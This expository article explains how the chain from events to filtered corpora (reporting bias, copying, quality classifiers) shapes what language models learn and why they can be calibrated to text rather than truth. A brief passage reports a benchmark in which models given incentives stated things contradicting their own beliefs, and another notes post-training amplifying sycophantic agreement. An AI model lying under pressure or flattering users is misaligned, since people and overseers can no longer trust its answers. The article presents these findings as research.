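# How the process that produces a text corpus, rather than truth, shapes what language models learn

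## What a text predictor is trained to match

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them in two stages. The first and longer stage, pretraining, starts with a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each token of the corpus well from the tokens before it. The result, called a base model, does little besides predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks whose solutions a program can check.

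Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. A corpus contains textbooks, court records, novels, advertisements, rumours and honest mistakes, all in the same form. Models trained this way still answer many factual questions correctly. The quantity that pretraining minimises helps explain why, and where they go wrong.

### Cross-entropy and its minimum

Training lowers the model's cross-entropy, which is its average loss over the whole corpus. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and 0.01 gives 4.61 nats, so the model is penalized heavily for confidently predicting the wrong token.

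Take a single context, the words "The capital of Australia is". Write $p(x)$ for how often token $x$ follows in the corpus, as a share of all cases, and $q(x)$ for the probability the model gives it. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

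The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no change to the model can alter it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the corpus. It is never negative. For every positive $z$, $\log z \le z-1$, with equality only at $z=1$, and so

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\;\le\;\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)\;\le\;0,$$

which reaches zero only when $q$ equals $p$ everywhere. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the corpus distribution. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, draws the practical consequence that a model's output probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the training data. Giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the text is frequency matching.

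Suppose 100 documents in the corpus name Australia's capital and are identical except for the last word, which is Sydney in sixty and Canberra, the correct answer, in forty. A predictor that gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4 has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67 nats on that word. This is the entropy of the last word's distribution in these documents, and no predictor can have a lower average loss. A predictor that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of 4.61 nats on sixty documents and 0.01 on the other forty, for an average of 2.77. That is about 2.1 nats above the minimum, and this excess is the predictor's KL divergence from the corpus distribution. A predictor that gives Sydney 0.99 and Canberra 0.01 averages 1.85 nats, a lower loss than the one that strongly favors the correct answer.

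*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can observe the distribution of language itself, so developers use a very large sample of text instead. Real documents also differ in more than one word. If the sixty were all posts on travel forums and the forty were all entries in gazetteers, a predictor sensitive to style could learn a separate answer for each kind and bring the loss close to zero. Its answer to a user would then depend on which kind of page the question resembled. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) isolates this effect in a toy corpus where each example pairs two statements, either both reliable or both open to corruption. A predictor does better on the second statement if it infers from the first which kind of pair it is reading. It can therefore learn to represent truth as a latent variable,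 a property that the text doesn't state but that helps to predict it.

### Truth, accuracy, calibration and honesty

The predictor that assigns 0.6 to Sydney and 0.4 to Canberra is perfect by the standard of its training, but it would misinform most people who asked it for Australia's capital. People use several words loosely to mean "getting it right", but those words have different meanings here. Whether a statement is true depends on the world, so Canberra is the capital however many web pages name Sydney. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are true, so a predictor that always outputs its likeliest answer scores zero on this question.

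A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. Training with cross-entropy calibrates a model to the text, so a continuation that the model gives a probability of 0.6 follows about 60% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should hold even for a model far from the lowest possible loss. If scaling all the probabilities above some threshold up or down would lower the loss, the model has not reached even a local minimum, and training can easily make such a simple adjustment.

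Base models are also fairly well calibrated to the truth. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was correct. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. They weren't trained for this, so the most likely explanation is that text about such questions is mostly right. The prompts may have helped, because each contained five worked examples, and the answers in text of that kind tend to be correct. In the Australian example, the model is calibrated to the text but not to the truth, because it gives 60% confidence to an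 answer that is always wrong.

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting what it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to test models. They gave a model a prompt with an incentive to state something false, then asked it the same factual question neutrally several times to find its stable answer. They counted contradictions between the two as lies. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

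Honesty is less clearly defined for a base model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses as true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the word differently, calling a predictor honest if its probabilities are calibrated and do not depend on the effects they will have, even though it can still be mistaken.

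### One corpus, different worlds

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the sceptical view in a simple form. Someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow "The first person to walk on the Moon was", given the statistics of public English text. Spelled out, the argument behind this has four premises:

1. Pretraining minimises log loss on the corpus.
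2. The corpus distribution is what minimises that loss.
3. The corpus-generating process, meaning everything that determines which text ends up in the corpus, fixes that distribution.
4. The same corpus could have arisen under different facts.

Facts therefore reach the predictor only through the text. A training run takes in a corpus, design choices and random numbers. If these inputs were the same in a world where Australia's capital is Canberra and a world where it is Sydney, training would produce the same model in both, and whichever capital it named would be wrong in at least one. By the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, nothing computed from a corpus alone can carry more information about the world than the corpus does.

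Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, formalizes this idea. Two states of the world are "linguistically equivalent" when every possible stretch of text has the same next-token probabilities in both. A model's internal encoding allows the lowest possible loss exactly when it separates every pair of states that the training contexts distinguish, and the simplest such encoding makes no other distinctions. The support for this is mainly mathematical, though Dalla Riva also checked it on very small models trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*, where the "state of the world" was the language of the text.

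An impossibility result in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023), presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, shows that a language model's most probable output is not guaranteed to be true. The paper represents the facts by a valuation, a function that assigns 1 to each possible state of affairs that obtains and 0 to each that does not. The model outputs the sentence with the highest probability given the corpus and the prompt. Training gives the model no access to the valuation, so it outputs the same sentence whichever valuation is the actual one. That sentence is false under any valuation that assigns 0 to the state of affairs it describes. In Bouyamourn's example, "Donald Trump won the 2020 Presidential election" could be the most probable string for some corpus and prompt, although Joe Biden won.

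A companion theorem implies that training only on true sentences does not guarantee true output either. If the model produces a sentence that does not paraphrase anything in the corpus, two ways of assigning truth values can agree on every training sentence and still disagree on the new one.

Both proofs are valid, but they establish rather little. They rule out a guarantee but don't show how often a model will be wrong, and Bouyamourn grants that the result does not mean models always hallucinate. The same reasoning would apply to a historian who works only from archives, or to anyone who draws conclusions from finite evidence. The proofs also vary the facts while holding the corpus fixed, so they don't account for how likely that corpus would be if the facts were different. Finally, the formalism treats each sentence as an indivisible unit that refers to one fact, a limitation Bouyamourn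 notes. This leaves out the logical and statistical ties between sentences, where a learner would find most of its evidence.

### How much of the argument survives

The premise that one corpus could arise under different facts is the most open to challenge, because events cause so much of the text that describes them. If Australia's parliament had sat in Sydney for the past century, embassy addresses, job advertisements, flight schedules and memoirs would read differently. A forger could in principle produce today's corpus in that world, but this is very unlikely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the corresponding argument about goals, that a system can track truth as a means to prediction without aiming at truth, much as natural selection for reproduction produced animals that perceive some things correctly.

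Two papers give direct evidence that text carries structure nobody wrote down explicitly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle inside word-embedding models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They explain this by a latent variable, something like the time of year, that affects which other words appear around each month's name. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could identify the city, though such inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

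Facts can be recoverable from text without the model holding anything like a map, so recovering them is weaker evidence of such a map than it looks. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), researchers can read a place's longitude from word statistics partly because names of eastern places appear alongside British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places alongside the names of American universities.

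This objection rules out the claim that facts are out of reach in general. How well a model can learn a fact from text depends on how much the text would change if the fact were different. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) quantify the related problem of recovering what a speaker means from the words alone. The uncertainty left after reading an utterance, $H(M\mid U)$, is the sum of $H(M\mid U,C)$, the ambiguity that remains even for someone who shares the speaker's context, and $I(M;C\mid U)$, the part that only context can resolve. The larger this sum, the lower the maximum rate of correct guesses, for any model and any amount of text. Their theorem does not bound knowledge of facts such as capital cities, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a model trained only on text cannot remove uncertainty that all the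 text leaves unresolved.

Real models also never reach the minimum. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. The models memorised until they reached that capacity, and only then began to generalise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take around a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model that can't store all its training data has to compress it, which favours regularities that cover many sentences.

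The shortfall matters more for rare questions than the loss figure suggests. Suppose the Australian context accounts for one token in a billion. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 there has about 2.1 nats of extra loss at that position, which raises its average loss by about two billionths of a nat, too little for any training run to detect. So a model can have almost exactly the lowest achievable loss and still differ completely from the corpus on a particular question. Its answer then depends on how it generalises from other text, such as the embassy addresses. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, that models with practically equal test loss can behave very differently outside their data.

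Because a model generalises, its output can depart from corpus frequencies, either toward the truth or away from it. The model may give the right answer even when most documents give a wrong one, depending partly on whether the false statements follow a rule of their own. It also produces falsehoods that no document contains. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated base model will make errors even when its training data has none, because for arbitrary facts such as an obscure person's birthday, no pattern distinguishes the correct date from other plausible ones.

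Post-training weakens the argument most, because it changes what the model is trained to do. An assistant's answers need not match corpus frequencies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruct models, the post-trained versions, were often overconfident where base models had been calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average across six models and calibration error by 13.1%. Post-training also reduces some imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often write them. It can do this because it adds sources of information that the corpus lacked. A program that passes its tests, or a proof that a checker accepts, provides a fact that no author had to write down. Human raters are a less reliable source, since a rater who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will reward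 that answer.

Post-training nevertheless preserves much of what pretraining established. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training and found factual knowledge stored in the same locations, with the internal direction that separates true from false statements nearly unchanged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training left the mechanisms for retrieving answers essentially untouched but amplified the components that carry a user's stated opinion. An assistant therefore gets its facts from the pretraining text or from the signals used in post-training, and those signals mostly act on what the model already learned from the text.

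### From the event to the training run

How strongly text responds to a fact is a property of the corpus-generating process, which runs through roughly these steps:

event → belief → writing → publication → copying → collection → filtering → training order

Australia's Parliament sits in Canberra. Some people know this, and others have heard only of Sydney and assume it sits there. Few in either group write down what they believe, because people tend to record the unusual and leave out the obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. Publishers print, correct or drop what they receive. Other sites copy certain pages many times. A crawler, the program that downloads web pages for the corpus, reaches some sites and misses others. A quality filter then scores the documents and discards those below a threshold. Developers train the model on what is left, in some order.

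Any step that makes some statements more likely than others to reach the corpus is a form of selection, and the effects of successive steps multiply. Suppose nine people in ten know that the capital is Canberra, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in its favour. The example corpus has 40 documents for Canberra and 60 for Sydney, so the later steps must favour Sydney by a factor of 13.5. This can happen without anyone lying. It is enough that people who think the capital is Sydney are three times as likely to write about it, that other sites copy their pages three times as often, and that those pages pass the filter one and a half times as often. Training order is different because it changes neither the corpus distribution nor the minimum of the training loss. It matters only because real training stops short of that minimum.

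Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare the whole chain that produces the training data to a camera pointed at the world. They argue that a good predictor has to model both the camera and the world, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect its model of the world to be detailed close to the writers and less detailed further away. A user can condition the predictor only on things the camera could show, so they can ask it to continue a page from a reputable atlas but can't condition it directly on where the capital is. If a fact leaves no trace that could enter the training data, pretraining gives the model no way to learn it.

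## What gets written down and what gets kept

Most facts appear somewhere in text, but the amount of text about a fact depends on more than how often it is true. The same formula describes both what people write down and what developers keep in the corpus.

Take statements that compete in the same context, such as "this banana is yellow" and "this banana is green". Write $h_i$ for how often statement $i$ holds and $w_i$ for the chance that someone writes it down when it holds. Its share of the text is

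$$t_i=\frac{h_i\,w_i}{\sum_j h_j\,w_j}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 bananas, of which 990 are yellow and 10 are green. Writers expect bananas to be yellow, so they mention the colour of only 1% of the yellow ones. They mention the colour of 60% of the green ones, because it shows that a banana isn't ready to eat. The text then contains 9.9 mentions of yellow bananas and 6 of green ones. Yellow bananas make up 99% of the bananas but only 62% of these mentions, although every mention is true. A predictor that matches these frequencies gives green a probability of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.01.

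With only two statements, the odds in the text equal the odds in the world multiplied by the ratio of the writing rates, which here is 99 × 1/60 = 1.65. The counts determine only this product. The text would contain the same proportions if 62% of bananas really were yellow and writers were equally likely to mention a banana's colour whatever it was. More text of the same kind therefore doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 62%. Recovering the 99% requires either knowledge of the writers' habits or other text in which those habits differ.

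The formula also covers false statements, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, if $h_i$ counts the people who believe a statement instead of the cases in which it holds. Anything that makes people more or less willing to write, including state censorship, changes $w_i$. Collection and filtering add a factor $k_i$, the chance that a written statement ends up in the corpus, so the statement's share of the corpus becomes proportional to $h_i w_i k_i$.

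### What writers leave out

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that speakers follow when they cooperate. His maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so someone who assumes that everybody knows the usual colour of a banana has no reason to state it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) studied how this affects large text collections by counting word sequences. One of their examples, repeated in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022), is that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

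Reporting bias is easy to measure with colour, because researchers can ask people what colour things are. An earlier test of language models took its correct colours from word pairs in Wikipedia, which have the same bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, avoided this by paying crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They rejected any batch of ratings that put spinach at less than half green.

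Their banana figures are more extreme than the invented ones above. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" appears 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana". If 99 in every 100 real bananas were yellow, writers would have to be about 430 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one.

Paik and colleagues sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that come in any colour, such as shirts. Writers mentioned colour least when it was most predictable, as Grice's maxim implies they should. In Google Books, a colour word preceded the name of a single-colour object 5.6% of the time on average, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few colours and 20.3% for the rest. The colour mentioned most often in the books matched the one people gave as most typical for only 43.9% of single-colour objects.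 The researchers also tested 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. The best model picked the typical colour for 42.9% of single-colour objects, no better than counting word pairs. Overall, the models' colour distributions were closer to those in text than to those people gave.

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to shape and material and also found signs of reporting bias. Some of the errors did not come from writers leaving out the obvious. In Wikipedia, the most likely colour of a penguin is blue, because the "blue penguin" is a species with its own article. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in their tests, and the researchers concluded that the remedy lay in the data.

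But the largest models they tried had well under two billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues put the same colour questions to much bigger ones in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). Given five worked examples, Google's PaLM correctly named the typical colour of single-colour objects 53.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 73.2% with 62 billion and 80.8% with 540 billion. The largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3%. As PaLM grew, the correlation of its answers with human judgements over all 521 objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with Google Books counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

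Large models may still be matching their training text. A large model can treat "most bananas are" as a different context from "she picked up a" and answer from text in which people spell out the obvious, such as picture books. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that typical colours may appear in longer passages that word-pair counts miss, and that writers may seldom use words like "most" alongside unusual colours. Scores also fell without the worked examples, to 53.0% for the largest version of PaLM and 71.2% for the largest version of GPT-3. The researchers didn't have the models' training data, so they could compare the answers only with counts from books and Wikipedia.

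### Newer tests of reporting bias

Those results are for models released between 2018 and 2022. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) still included both colour datasets among its tests for ranking statements by plausibility, but most of the newer evidence comes from other tasks.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a model's probability of writing "heads" equals a coin's probability of landing heads only if the training text reports coin tosses faithfully and at their real rates. They cite a 2025 finding by Gupta and colleagues that models lean towards heads even when told in the prompt that the coin is fair. They recommend having the model state a probability in its answer, instead of reading one off its output layer. For bananas, that means asking what percentage are yellow. The stated figure also comes from training, so it can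 be wrong, but it doesn't depend directly on how often writers put "yellow" before "banana".

The most detailed recent study concerns models that process images together with text. A person who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to predict four things that caption writers leave out: where objects stand relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They then checked LAION, which contains about two billion images with captions taken from web pages. The word "black" occurs in 3.2% of the captions, but by their estimate only 1.7% actually convey a count, 0.2% an order in time, 0.1% a spatial relation and 0.1% an absence.

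Among 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, more data and more parameters improved counting but hardly helped with spatial relations, time or negation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that the omissions aren't limited to English speakers. Commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations, 97.0% on time and 88.2% on counting, but only 64.7% on negation, which people found trivial. GPT-4o scored 22.2% on negation, below the 25% expected from guessing.

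These scores don't fit the paper's title well. Either scale helped or the companies deliberately collected the missing kinds of description, and outsiders can't tell which because the training data are secret. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap remains in models from 2025 and 2026.

Kamath and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from an experiment on the writers themselves. They asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an older dataset, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned the order of events. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Because the photographs stayed the same, the change came entirely from the writing rate, $w$. Training on less biased data also somewhat improved LLaVA, an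 open model. It scored 49.8% on counting at first, 50.7% after further training on ordinary data, and 54.4% after further training on the same amount of data, 39% of which involved counting.

### Working backwards from writers' habits

Anyone who knew the writing rates could undo the selection. Dividing the 9.9 mentions of yellow bananas by 0.01 and the 6 mentions of green ones by 0.6 recovers the original counts of 990 and 10. Similarly, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that if writers follow a known rule, the probabilities of their texts can be used to work out which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is.

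The proof is easiest for speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Let $b$ stand for a speaker's beliefs and $n(b)$ for the number of sentences true according to them, and let $\mathbf 1_x(b)$ be 1 if sentence $x$ is among these and 0 if not. Compare the probability that a speaker says $x$ twice with the probability of saying $x$ and then $y$:

$$p(xx)-p(xy)=\mathbb E_b\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1_x(b)\,\bigl(1-\mathbf 1_y(b)\bigr)}{n(b)^2}\right].$$

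No term inside the expectation can be negative, so the difference is zero only if no possible set of beliefs makes $x$ true and $y$ false, that is, only if $x$ entails $y$.

Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes that they weigh the information a sentence gives the listener against the effort of saying it. A redundant sentence gives no information, so its probability, relative to that of simply stopping, depends only on the effort. Saying $y$ twice is certainly redundant and so provides a benchmark. It follows that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

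$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\;\mathrm{stop})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\;\mathrm{stop})}.$$

Saying "I have a cat" right after "I have two cats" is as odd as saying it twice, which shows that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat."

The theorem assumes a perfect language model. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for entailments between four-word sentences, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. The method also recovers meanings rather than facts. Speakers must be sincere but can be wrong, so a corpus written by people who all believed that Sydney was Australia's capital could still yield correct entailments.

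*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory on real text. It computed the entailment score with probabilities from GPT-2, OPT, Llama and related models, on sentence pairs that people had already labelled. On the broad datasets, the score separated entailing pairs from the rest well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, because entailed sentences were more likely to follow rather than less.

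The fault lay in the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. The researchers searched several collections for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entail. These made up 0.24% of the sentences they checked in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a news collection. A speaker who avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences per 100,000. Writers restate points and draw conclusions, particularly when they explain something. The original version of the test still worked better for some constructions, including sentences joined by "and" or "or".

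So next-word prediction picks up some of what sentences mean, but a researcher who trusted the theoretical rule would have classified most pairs backwards. Merrill and colleagues could see the error only because they had labels from outside the models. Without such labels, someone correcting a corpus for selection has no comparable warning if the habits they assumed are wrong.

### How a quality filter works

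A crawl of the web contains navigation menus, spam, fragments of code and endless privacy policies alongside prose. Developers remove some of this with fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols, and use language-identification programs to keep, say, only English. Many then apply a classifier as a quality filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

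1. Developers choose a reference set of documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and draw a random sample from the crawl.
2. A program turns each document into numbers. These can be counts of short word sequences, or an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
3. Developers train a classifier, often a logistic regression, to tell which of the two sets a document came from.
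4. The classifier gives every document in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the document is to belong to the reference set.
5. Developers keep the top-scoring fraction. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead sampled documents at random, with better odds for higher scores.

With equal numbers from each set, a perfect classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)},$$

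where the two probabilities are how common such a document is in the reference set and in the crawl. Truth doesn't appear in this expression. It can affect the score only through its association with subject and style. If false medical claims mostly sit on pages that read like spam, the filter removes them along with the spam, but it lets through a false claim in well-edited prose.

A quality filter works mainly by removing typical crawl text. Its formula scores a document partly on how rare it is in the crawl and partly on how common it is in the reference set, so a stricter filter doesn't necessarily bring the data closer to the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by training models of 350 million parameters on a large crawl, filtered against various reference sets and to various degrees. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on a set of science questions. For most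 reference sets, however, the models got better at predicting the reference text at first and then got worse as the filter tightened.

The researchers also proposed a test of whether a classifier's score measures quality. If two sets of text really differ in quality, a model trained on the cleaner set should predict even the messier set better than a model trained on the messier set, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held for mixtures that the researchers had deliberately made cleaner or dirtier, but not for the subsets chosen by the classifier. They concluded that the classifier's scores mostly reflect similarity of style and subject.

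### What passes the filter

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description to find out what it lets through. They trained the replica to distinguish a reference set from 240 million words of a 2019 web crawl. The reference set contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The replica correctly identified the origin of 91.7% of a held-out test sample.

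The researchers then needed text by many kinds of people on comparable subjects, with some record of where the writers lived, so they used American high school newspapers. They gathered 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019, and used postcodes to link the schools to census data.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

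Wealth and location had smaller effects. Across 968 schools, with other factors held fixed, a school's average score was one point higher for each doubling of local home values, each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, each 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of the population, and each quadrupling of the number of pupils. These advantages often occur together, so the gap between a rich suburb and a poor rural county can be considerable. Still, all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools whose websites were built on one particular template.

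The study's most direct evidence about truth comes from professional news. Using an existing list of outlets rated for factual reliability, the researchers scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085) on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A real difference is still possible, but with samples this large it would have to be small. This p-value corresponds to a largest gap of about two percentage points, so wherever developers set the cutoff, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by no more than that.

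In the selection formula, $k$ was nearly the same for both groups, so the filter would leave their proportions in the corpus roughly unchanged. But the ratings apply to outlets, and an unreliable outlet also prints many true sentences, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how the filter treats true and false statements.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other human standards. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

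A much larger study found similar preferences beyond school newspapers, across the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves, and ran ten published quality and language filters on another page from each site. If filters ignored occupation, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove about a tenth of each occupation's pages. With a filter like GPT-3's, home inspectors lost 33%. When the researchers kept only the top tenth, news correspondents kept 38% of their pages. With a filter trained only on pages linked from Reddit, game developers kept 43%.

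Language filters removed pages from some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages mix English with another language. Contrary to some of the suspicions behind the study, individuals' pages generally passed more often than organisations' pages, and a country's filter scores had no significant relation to its economic output.

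Removing pages about a subject reduces how much a model can learn about it, but does not necessarily change which answer the remaining pages favour. That answer changes when a filter gives low scores to pages written by the people who know the subject best. For example, if home inspectors describe damp more accurately than magazines do, discarding the inspectors' pages lowers the share of the remaining text about damp that is accurate.

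Developers keep using these filters because they improve the models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compares 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on different versions of two public corpora. Removing the 9% of one corpus that a quality classifier scored lowest raised average performance on question answering by 2.5%. Removing more than half of the corpus this way still raised it by 0.7%, while removing the highest-scoring 27% instead lowered it by 3.1%.

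The gains didn't follow the quality scores in any simple way. Academic and biomedical text ranked among the lowest, yet performance on questions from those fields improved the most, by about 6% each with the lightest filter. Books ranked among the highest, but performance on questions about them got worse at every setting. A filter can evidently help a model answer more questions correctly without distinguishing true statements from false ones. This is probably because a model learns very little from a page of repeated menu items, so removing such pages leaves more of the training run for pages that contain information.

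Most of the filters in Nait Saada and colleagues' survey, revised in June 2026, still compare documents with a reference set. Besides Wikipedia and books, these sets now include popular explanations from Reddit and collections of instructions with model answers. Other methods measure how predictable a document is to a language model, look for toxic language, combine several quality scores, or estimate how close a document is to the tasks developers will test the model on. The survey describes none of these methods as scoring factual accuracy, but companies publish little about their own filters, so one of them may use a filter that scores it.

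A filter that selected for truth would need its own source of facts. A classifier trained on Wikipedia learns the style of Wikipedia articles, and a language model used to check claims relies on its own training text. Ratings of news outlets, like those Gururangan and colleagues used, come from people who check stories, but the ratings cover only a small part of the web and don't apply to individual statements.

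### What a provenance audit can establish

A provenance audit tries to reconstruct where a corpus's documents came from, who wrote them and how developers processed them. Some of this is straightforward if the corpus is public. Gururangan and colleagues counted the sites in OpenWebText and found that 1% of its 311,000 domains supplied 75% of the documents, with large British and American news organisations as the top sources.

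The dates of texts are also worth recovering. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of the same corpus from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The models performed worse the further the test questions were in time from the training text, whether they were older or newer. Extra training on text from the same period as the questions did not fully restore performance.

Many corpora can't be audited directly because they aren't fully public. Longpre and colleagues tabulated 17 well-known models and model families up to early 2023. The complete training data were public for two, the component collections but not the final mixture were public for eight, and the data were not public for seven. An auditor of a closed corpus can rebuild a filter from its description, as Gururangan and colleagues did, but can't confirm that the developer's version behaved the same way.

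Even a public crawl seldom records who wrote its pages. The self-descriptions that Lucy and colleagues used are a partial substitute. They could assign a country to 63% of their websites, and those labels were 91% accurate in a manual check. But a site's owner may not have written every page on it, and most of the web has no such description. The researchers also point out that self-descriptions have their own reporting bias, since people mention only some facts about themselves.

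Even if a complete record showed that a newspaper printed a sentence on a certain day, that would not establish that the sentence is true. Web addresses and author names help a model only if developers include them in the training text, and most corpora leave them out.

An auditor who has both the raw crawl and the filter can calculate $k$ in the selection formula for any group of documents by counting what went in and what came out. The writing rate $w$ is harder to measure because it depends on cases that nobody wrote about. In the banana example, the auditor could trace every mention of yellow or green to its author, but the corpus has no record of the 980 yellow bananas whose colour went unmentioned. Learning about them requires evidence from outside the text, which is why Paik and colleagues had to ask people what colour things are.

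## When a state coordinates what is published

A government that controls the press can change a corpus by publishing large amounts of text it has written or approved and by removing text that criticises it. It doesn't need to contact the companies that train language models, because their crawlers collect whatever is online.

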